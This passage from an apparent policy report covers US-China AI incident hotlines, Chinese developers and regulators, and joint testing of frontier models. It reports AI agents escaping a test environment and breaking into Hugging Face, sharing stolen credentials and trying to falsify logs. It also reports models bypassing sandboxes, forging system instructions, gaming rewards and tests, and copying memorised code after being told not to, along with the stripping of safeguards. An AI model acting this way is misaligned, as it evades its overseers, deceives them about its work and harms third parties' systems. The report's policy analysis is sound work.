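The most useful thing the leaders could do is approve a standard form and a list of events in advance, so that duty officers could acknowledge a message or send a first notice without asking anyone. Substantive replies would still need senior approval. Beijing could still order its staff to ignore the line, but messages would no longer go unacknowledged just because nobody had permission to respond.

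Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side, because it already hosts the American nuclear centre. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, would provide the technical staff. Lee and Hedlin put CAISI's budget at $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. On the Chinese side, Elmgren and Koh pair the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator, and consider letting the regulator lead because it has the experts.

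They want civilians at both ends because military contacts are usually the first to suffer in a political quarrel. The Straits Times reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University instead proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated cyber defences could escalate faster than people can intervene. He has a point about speed, but the record of the existing defence line is a strong reason not to rely on a military line alone.

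Brookings thinks Triolo's crisis mechanism with agreed red lines is too ambitious for the early talks. It would start with regular meetings of technical experts, perhaps with a promise to call each other if something urgent happens. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would have such meetings agree on definitions, write the notification procedure and review incidents afterwards. They model this on the talks the two militaries hold about encounters at sea. The plans are compatible, since people who meet several times a year could both write the notification form and answer the crisis line.

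The staff at each end of the channel should also have a model ready that they can run privately. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse its attack logs with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines.

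### What the first message contains

Elmgren and Koh suggest building the form from existing ones, such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents. Those mostly help researchers to compare incidents afterwards, while a duty officer at three in the morning needs something much shorter. If an American lab's agent had broken into a Chinese company, the first message might read:

> Notice 1, 14:10 UTC. This is a real event, not an exercise. An AI agent under test at a US company entered servers in Shanghai through stolen user accounts, starting about 22:00 UTC yesterday. We have found no sign that any government agency ordered this. The company cut the agent's connection at 14:02 UTC. Please block the attached accounts and addresses. We do not know how many servers the agent affected or what data, if any, it copied. We will send the next update at 16:10 UTC.

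An incident notice should state what is still unknown as well as what is known. In its first notice, Hugging Face said it had not finished assessing the damage and didn't know which model was behind the attack. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later corrected what it had said about the campaign's length, the datasets and the role of outside parties. A government will find it hard to retract a guess it has stated as fact, so each notice should be numbered and replace the one before it.

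The receiver also has to know that the message is genuine. A forged notice could start a crisis, and AI can now imitate an official's voice, which is another reason to use text. On the 1963 hotline, each side supplied the encryption tapes for its own messages through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its secret coding methods. The modern equivalent would be to exchange digital signing keys in person, with a second route, such as a call to the embassy, for confirming anything alarming. The equipment should also be separate from ordinary government networks, in case the agent has broken into them.

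The 48-hour wait on the defence line is far too long for an AI incident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents went from a foothold on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator control of several server clusters in under 13 hours. A reasonable target would be to acknowledge a message within minutes and send a first notice within an hour of identifying the source, even if little else is known.

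### What the receiver may ask and what stays secret

The proposals barely cover follow-up questions. In the first hours, the receiver needs to know whether the event is ongoing, what to block, whether anyone authorised it and when the next update is due. It does not need the model's weights, the test questions or complete logs. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to be voluntary, so the sender could decline to answer, but it should at least have to say so. Longer questions can wait for the review afterwards.

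Software flaws are the hardest secrets to handle when reporting an incident. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities, and describing one to a rival government before it is fixed would give that government a way to attack. Chinese rules in force since 2021 also restrict companies from giving unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A notice can usually list the accounts and addresses to block without explaining how the agent got in. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

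Stolen models would be hard to discuss at all. Elmgren and Koh include theft by third parties in the channel's scope. But in September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models and said Beijing probably knew, so an American notice about a stolen model could easily look like another accusation.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a cross-border case

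The real incident happened without such a channel, and the company responsible was among the last to understand it. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal software server. They took the server offline and fixed the flaw, and testing resumed two days later. The agents found another way out and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

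Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to Willison's timeline, which is based on a talk by OpenAI, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was affected. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, and realised that its own agents were the attackers.

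Suppose that the victim had been a company in Shanghai, and that the channel worked as described above.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | An agent under test at an American lab runs code on a server in Shanghai. It comes in through a stolen account and a cloud service in a third country. |
| 2 | The Shanghai company's monitoring software raises an alarm. |
| 5 | Engineers confirm a break-in and see thousands of automated actions. |
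| 9 | The company informs the Chinese regulator, just within the four-hour limit. |
| 10 | Chinese duty officers send Washington a query marked "cause unknown", with addresses, times and account names. Washington acknowledges it within minutes. |
| 11 | CAISI asks the large American labs to search their logs. |
| 13 | The agents gain administrator control of the company's server clusters. |
| 16 | One lab finds a match and cuts the connection. Washington sends the notice quoted above. |
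| 18 | Washington sends the first update, with a fuller list of stolen accounts. |

A false alarm would arise at hour 2 or hour 10. The intruder might be an ordinary criminal using an open-weight model and a rented American server, and Hugging Face could not rule out something similar from its own logs. Such a mistake would do far less harm if the Chinese message were a question rather than an accusation.

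The late report could come at hour 11. OpenAI did not suspect itself even after Hugging Face had described the attack in public, so a lab might honestly answer no if CAISI asked whether it was responsible. A list of accounts and addresses gives the lab something to search for. Without a query from outside, the lab might take as long as OpenAI did, and what would have happened at hour 16 would happen on day nine. The lab could have reported weeks earlier, when it saw its agents escaping their test environment, but none of the laws in the table clearly requires a report at that stage.

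Suspicion of a deliberate attack could begin at hour 5 and would not end with the American notice, because an attacker would also claim that it was all an accident in a test. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way. The real case would make that harder because the agents shared stolen credentials on a hidden message board and, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, tried to falsify logs. China's state security minister had also already warned that American models could threaten critical infrastructure.

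The exact time of the cut-off helps a little, because Chinese engineers can check their own logs to see whether the activity stopped at 14:02. A match would support the claim that Washington had found the source, but not the claim that the attack was unintended. To judge intent, the Chinese side would have to examine the lab's test instructions and logs, or trust someone who had. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but a Chinese minister would be much less likely to say so on the second day.

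### When the model is Chinese

The closest reported Chinese counterpart came in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited in a Reuters report carried by The Standard. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, so getting past one is much less serious than breaking into another company. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems.

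The countries in the Shanghai example can simply be reversed if Moonshot runs the test on its own machines. Beijing would then have to find the lab, and Washington would have to decide whether to believe the explanation. In the British case, however, the model was Chinese but the test and its logs were in the United Kingdom. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so a company in any country could download it and lose control of it without Moonshot knowing.

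Bessent described the channel as a way for a government to report incidents involving its own models. This would work badly when a model is running outside the country that trained it. If an American company lost control of a copy of Kimi K3 and the copy broke into a server in Shanghai, the model would be Chinese, but only the Americans could find the logs and switch it off. The country where the agent is running should therefore have the duty to notify, whoever trained the model. The developer's government would still need a copy of the notice, because other users of the same model might have the same problem.

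## Finding counterparts among Chinese developers and institutes

No organisation in China both tests frontier models for catastrophic risks and decides whether their developers may release them. The developers know most about how their models behave, a few state-backed laboratories can run serious tests, and the ministries that could require such tests have little expertise in them. A foreign official or researcher therefore needs different counterparts for different purposes, and should know beforehand what each is allowed to promise.

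### What the developers have disclosed

In late 2026, the companies to start with are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad). Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and MiniMax also train large models. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba a D− and DeepSeek an F. None of the three had published a safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The American company xAI and France's Mistral also failed, so poor grades are not unique to China. But METR's earlier *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks, including ones from developers in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China.

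Without frameworks, outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish in technical papers and what they do before a release. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviewed the papers in October 2026. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* covered recent releases for Bloomberg a month later.

| Developer | What it has disclosed or done | What is missing |
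|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August 2026 | A safety framework; its public list of software flaws, which it took down |
| Alibaba | Published a comparison of how often models try to leave a sandbox; kept back the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model | A safety framework |
| DeepSeek | Reported that its model got around a block on network access, tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems | A safety framework |
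| Moonshot | Reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training; reduced offensive cyber abilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Any mention of Kimi K3's tendency to leave the sandbox in search of answers |
| MiniMax | Described its models gaming their rewards in mathematics and role-play | Anything on sandbox escapes |

DeepSeek got the lowest grade of the three Chinese companies in the Index, yet its technical papers are the most candid, so a company's grade is a poor guide to how much its engineers might tell a visitor. None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or damaging another company's systems. Such incidents may not have happened, but Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities and not to the public, so their absence from the papers is only weak evidence that they haven't. Zhipu's list of flaws shows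 how a company can disclose less over time. Zhipu said it had listed only flaws that were already public, yet it now says on its website that future findings will appear in state databases.

The companies have recently done more about cyberattacks than their published policies suggest. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba acted after Beijing proposed an export ban on AI with strong hacking abilities, but Zhipu had carried out its review two months before the proposal, so fear of the ban can't be the only motive. The precautions are also limited. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu acknowledged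 that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 after it published the weights.

The right counterpart at ByteDance is harder to identify. The company has set up a department for AI data and safety at the same level as its main product divisions, but the duties listed in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) are mostly about finding, cleaning and grading training data. A visitor would want to ask who tests models for weapons knowledge or sandbox escapes before assuming this is the right office.

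A developer could commit, on its own authority, to naming a contact for incidents, describing its tests for dangerous capabilities, and publishing weights only after outsiders have had a few weeks to examine the model through a controlled connection. Zhipu is probably the best first approach. It was the only one of the three graded Chinese companies to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and it has already staged one release. It is not cautious in every respect, since one of its leading figures, Tang Jie, has named superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as its goals. DeepSeek would be a more valuable partner if it agreed, because its models are popular with attackers. Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

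### Promises the companies have already made

Zhipu has an unmet commitment that a foreign government could reasonably raise. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, that stated the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that point.

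According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments by October 2025. Zhipu still had not published a framework in July 2026, seventeen months after the deadline. An American who raises this should expect an awkward reply, because the Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

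More companies signed a Chinese set of commitments, though these require less. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with a state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced that seventeen companies had signed, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work and support research on frontier risks. The commitments don't oblige a company to hold back a model that turns out to be dangerous. Companies restated them in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek did not take part.

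The most detailed Chinese document is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing advisory organisation that specialises in AI safety. It uses two kinds of threshold for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release, while crossing a red line means suspending development or deployment. The two organisations also published test results for existing models, which AI Frontiers describes as building on best practice elsewhere.

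This framework gives negotiators a Chinese text to start from, though it doesn't bind any commercial developer. Asking Zhipu or Moonshot to adopt thresholds written in Shanghai would be much easier than asking them to copy Anthropic's. The Shanghai laboratory could apply the thresholds to its own Intern models immediately.

### What Chinese law tests before release

China has required testing before release for longer than the United States has, but mostly for different risks. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to assess the service and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration. A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out the tests and lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination and infringement of intellectual property. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions,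 and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable.

On ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that companies delayed releases for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the rules. Approval has since become more like registration. Companies still spend many working hours on the tests, "the overwhelming majority" of them on political and social content. Sheehan thinks the same regulatory system could handle AI-enabled cyberattacks about as smoothly as any country could, if the Communist Party came to see them as a comparable threat.

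As of November 2026, these rules did not require a company to show that its model could not help make a pathogen or escape from a sandbox. They also cover only services for the public in China, so they would not apply to a model still in internal testing, the stage at which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

TC260, the standards committee that works with the regulator, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it discussed catastrophic risks and open-weight models in more depth than the first version. Version 3.0 followed a year later. The framework is advisory, and an AI clause that lawmakers added to the Cybersecurity Law created no binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. TC260 now has a working group on AI safety (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*),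 and China's economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards. A mandatory test for dangerous capabilities would probably come through the working group or the new standards.

CAICT, the think tank behind the industry commitments, already offers safety tests, but they are voluntary, so a company worried about its results can decline to take part. CAICT has widened its safety benchmark to include frontier risks, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it is inviting companies to register for assessment.

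The strongest thresholds in any Chinese rule are in the export controls that the commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026. According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. A separate category of frontier models would need an export licence. A model would fall into this category if it had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers also called weights), used at least 10²⁶ FLOP in training, or ranked in the top ten of a Chinese or international leaderboard.

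Beijing wrote the draft to keep technology in China, but enforcing it would require someone to measure whether a model can escape or replicate, two of the things foreign safety researchers most want China to test. The draft could also obstruct joint testing, since sending an unreleased model's weights to a laboratory in London or Washington would presumably count as an export. The ban exempts technology already in the public domain, so testers abroad would face less legal risk if they waited until the weights were public.

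### Why China has no equivalent of the British or American institute

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI test frontier models by arrangement with the developers. In China, several organisations share that job. Asia Society observes that the people who know the most about testing often have no regulatory power, while the officials who have that power lack specialists. It lists at least eight Chinese bodies with a role, including the cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry, the police, the state security ministry and the army. The United States has a milder form of the same problem, because CAISI can test a model but no single agency is responsible for decisions about release or diplomacy with China.

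China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit, as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its Chinese name, which calls it a research network, is more accurate. Members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of AI. Its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the governance scholar Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that its main function was to represent China in international discussions and that it had no testing role. It cannot order a company to submit a model or delay a release.

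For a visitor with a specific request, the choice of counterpart looks roughly like this:

| Purpose | Whom to approach | What they could agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Compare test methods | Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT | Run the same tests on published models and exchange results |
| Make a test compulsory | The Cyberspace Administration and TC260 | Add dangerous capabilities to a national standard |
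| Examine an unreleased model abroad | The developer, then the commerce ministry | Controlled access, with an export licence if the draft rules take effect |
| Bring scientists together | CnAISDA | Nominate experts and host meetings |
| Make a promise between governments | The officials in the AI dialogue | A text that ministries then have to carry out |

CnAISDA is a sensible first contact for someone who needs introductions, because its members know most of the people in the other rows. Its agreement does not commit the government or DeepSeek.

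Concordia AI can also help with introductions, and it produces its own evidence. Its monitoring platform, described in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, began by tracking cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. Kwan Yee Ng, who works at Concordia, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But Concordia is not a government agency, and it depends on good relations with both sides.

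China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would be a poor route to a bilateral testing agreement, though as a diplomatic organisation it might one day help countries with little expertise agree on common standards. Premier Li Qiang put the idea forward in July 2025, when Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* called its details and timetable vague. It had begun to sign up members by July 2026. According to a Reuters report summarised in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), the White House was drafting plans in August to make countries choose a side in AI and stay out of Beijing's framework. A European government that joined to talk about safety could therefore annoy Washington.

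### Unofficial dialogues and whether officials listen

Scientists and former officials from the two countries kept meeting while the governments were not talking. The best-known scientific series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, now run by the Safe AI Forum. Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have been among its leading participants. Participants at its March 2024 meeting in Beijing drew up a list of red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. In Venice that September, participants called for countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and develop ways to verify safety claims. In a statement from Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and governments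 to agree on verifiable red lines.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a separate dialogue since 2019, mostly about AI in military and national security affairs. Its most tangible product is a shared glossary of AI terms. A glossary could help officials, because the two governments now have a dialogue that goes by two names and has no public definition of an incident.

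Smaller groups have gone into more technical detail. Three experts travelled to Beijing to discuss loss of control, and one of them presented a method borrowed from intelligence agencies for spotting early signs of it (Institute for Security and Technology, *Ahead of Beijing*). In November 2026, Chinese, American and European researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more engagement with public authorities and industry.

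It is hard to show that any of this changed policy. The best evidence is who took part. Fu Ying and Xue Lan both have long experience of advising or serving the state. Zeng Yi, who directs a safety institute under the Beijing city government, wrote on 30 September for *Study Times*, a newspaper that the Central Party School publishes for officials. He warned of an AI "Chernobyl moment" and argued that nobody should deploy superintelligence until scientists had confirmed that people could control it. He also wanted humans to stay involved in any recursive self-improvement and wanted countries to define red lines together. Colville thinks many of these ideas will be new to Zeng's readers. The October export draft also names self-replication, the first item on the 2024 list of red lines, though its drafters could easily have taken that from elsewhere.

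However, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judged that academic debates seemed to have limited influence on policymaking. Late in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the regulator was publicly warning about loss of control. Mythos and the Hugging Face attack came in between and probably did more to change officials' minds than any conference. The dialogues may still have mattered, because officials who suddenly wanted advice could turn to people who had been discussing the problem with foreigners for years.

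### Travel approval, company ties and suspicion

The people worth meeting often cannot travel freely. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that staff working on strategically important AI projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official permission to leave China, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Beijing had reportedly advised AI executives against visiting the United States as early as March 2025. In September 2026, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the requirement now also covered the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to a request for comment on the second. The restrictions are not a complete ban, but an organiser should expect late cancellations.

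The simplest option is to hold technical meetings in China. Video calls also work for comparing methods. Inviting university scholars to a third country is easier still, but a scholar may know much less than a company engineer about how a particular model behaved in training.

The companies' relationship with the state limits what they can say in any setting. Chinese law obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, so a foreign visitor should assume that anything said to a developer may reach the government. That does no harm in many safety conversations and may help, but it matters a great deal if the visitor brings unpublished test questions about pathogens. The United States also accuses leading Chinese firms of military ties, which Alibaba and Zhipu deny. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, and two months later it added the Beijing Academy of AI,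 which had co-hosted the red-lines meeting. Americans generally need a licence to send controlled technology to listed organisations. Published research is exempt, but unpublished testing software might not be, so a lawyer should review the agenda first.

Suspicion in Washington goes beyond individual companies. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on national security risks, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and calls those systems "a serious and growing threat". People who share that view may see safety talks as a way for China to gather technology. The risk is real for some topics, such as the techniques testers use to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities. But the main public accusations against Chinese companies concern copying models by querying them in bulk, which they could do without any talks. Beijing has a similar worry, and the travel rules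 are partly meant to stop Chinese know-how from reaching the United States. Sensible first subjects are therefore those that neither side would mind the other learning about, such as definitions, thresholds, the format of test reports and lessons from incidents that are already public.

Americans writing in Lawfare reported that practically all the AI researchers they met in China complained about the shortage of advanced chips. In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share powerful AI with everyone, and ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found the response in Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supportive. An invitation from Anthropic might therefore get a worse reception than the same invitation from a university or the British institute.

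A serious accident could end even existing contacts. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium accepts that Beijing takes AI risk seriously, but on the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she says its handling of COVID-19 suggests it would cut off contact rather than share what had happened. If she is right, foreign testers should get to know the engineers at Moonshot or DeepSeek before an accident, because they are unlikely to get permission for a first meeting during one.

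## Testing Chinese and American models together

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot publish the weights of most of their models, so foreign testers with enough chips can download and test them without involving the developers or showing them the questions. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and do not offer their services in mainland China, so Chinese testers are left with weaker American models whose weights are published, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

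### What government testers found in 2026

CAISI, the American testing office, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both examined several Chinese models during the year. The fullest results are in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports the American estimate for GLM-5.3, the newest of the four models.

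| Model | Tester | Main results | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 32% on hard hacking puzzles, against 71% for GPT-5.5; almost level in mathematics | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months on short tasks, more on long attacks |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on long attacks | 4 to 7 months |
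| Kimi K3 | Both | 32% on building exploits (working attacks on software flaws); 24% for GLM-5.2 | No estimate |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | The most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far | About 4 months |

CAISI uses a method from school examinations to estimate how many months a Chinese model lags behind American ones. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got about 800 points and GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. The lag is the time since an American model reached the Chinese model's level. For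 DeepSeek V4 Pro, that American model was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's account differs most from DeepSeek's on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose questions are not public. On one of those two, a programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and it checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing DeepSeek's score on a public science test.

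The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and cites an independent index on which the gap between American and Chinese models stayed roughly constant while CAISI's measure of it widened. CAISI belongs to the department that writes the chip controls. Choosing the tests in advance prevents CAISI from dropping inconvenient results, but the choice of tests can still affect the scores. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight, and it estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from only some of the questions in a single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

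The joint test of Kimi K3 also included a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the result shows little more than that the model can attack small, badly protected systems. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which is the right way to compare capabilities, but the American companies' customers don't get those versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

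### Why other testers got different answers

The results reported for GLM-5.3 show how much a score depends on who counts and how. ExploitBench, the public benchmark behind Kimi K3's 32%, tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Zhipu claimed 54.4% for GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, or 12%. Both figures can be right because the benchmark gives partial credit. Kimi K3 scored 32% without gaining full control of the target on any of the 41 tasks.

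Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, announced in April, produced 56 complete exploits. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, so Anthropic's test and the American government's both suggest a gap of about four months. Simple techniques also got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, according to Anthropic's report on the test, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous, but anyone can download the model and repeat the tests. Japan's AI safety institute tested GLM-5.3 in October and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

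Private firms disagree more. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. In contrast, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes an Israeli firm's test in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five American models at finding flaws planted in web applications. Each model ran inside the firm's own four-agent system, so the result partly reflects how well the model suited that system.

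A correct answer can also come from memory. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced existing code after Irregular told it not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined. A tester who recorded only successes would have overestimated the model's ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

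### What a test of published weights misses

A company's internal models are newer than the ones it publishes, and nobody outside can download them. OpenAI lost control of its agents during an internal test, and a review of public models would not have warned anyone. Companies may also release fewer open-weight models. Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship, and analysts interviewed for *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) said that Beijing might soon change its rules on open weights.

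Users can also make an open model more dangerous after its release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that a few thousand dollars' worth of compute is enough to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards, and Anthropic's researchers made a version without them. Further training could add skills. UK AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

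The developers know things that outsiders would take months to find, but they rarely publish them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them. Only nine had results available by the time of release. The companies may have tested many more in private.

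Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described the scenario as probably fictional. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, testers learn little about how it will behave in actual use.

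Time pressure makes these problems worse. *Red Lines*, the American report on Chinese AI, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a translation on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026). The first results for Kimi K3 took a week and covered only some of the usual cyber tests. Three days would be enough to issue an alert but not to judge what a modified version could do.

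### What allies learned from testing the same models

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member, although the network has tested models in Mandarin.

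The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Early in 2025 a larger group tested two open-weight models in ten languages. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and automatic graders sometimes disagreed with human graders. A third exercise, also in 2025, covered AI agents, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The participants focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models, because agents' scores depend heavily on the tools and time they get.

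These governments were friendly and had no reason to mislead each other, but they still had to reconcile their numbers. If American and Chinese testers got different scores for the same model, the most likely explanation would therefore be a difference in how they set up the tests, and they would have to rule that out before accusing anyone of cheating.

China could take part in a testing exercise without joining the network. Shanghai AI Laboratory can also use the published benchmarks and open-weight models, and Singapore, which led much of the network's testing, has reasonable relations with both China and the United States. Full membership would be harder, because several members share intelligence with the United States and would not discuss unpublished attack methods in front of Chinese officials.

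### Six steps from shared words to shared offices

Cooperation can start with things that are already public and move towards things that each side guards.

| Step | What they share | What could leak | Legal barriers | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
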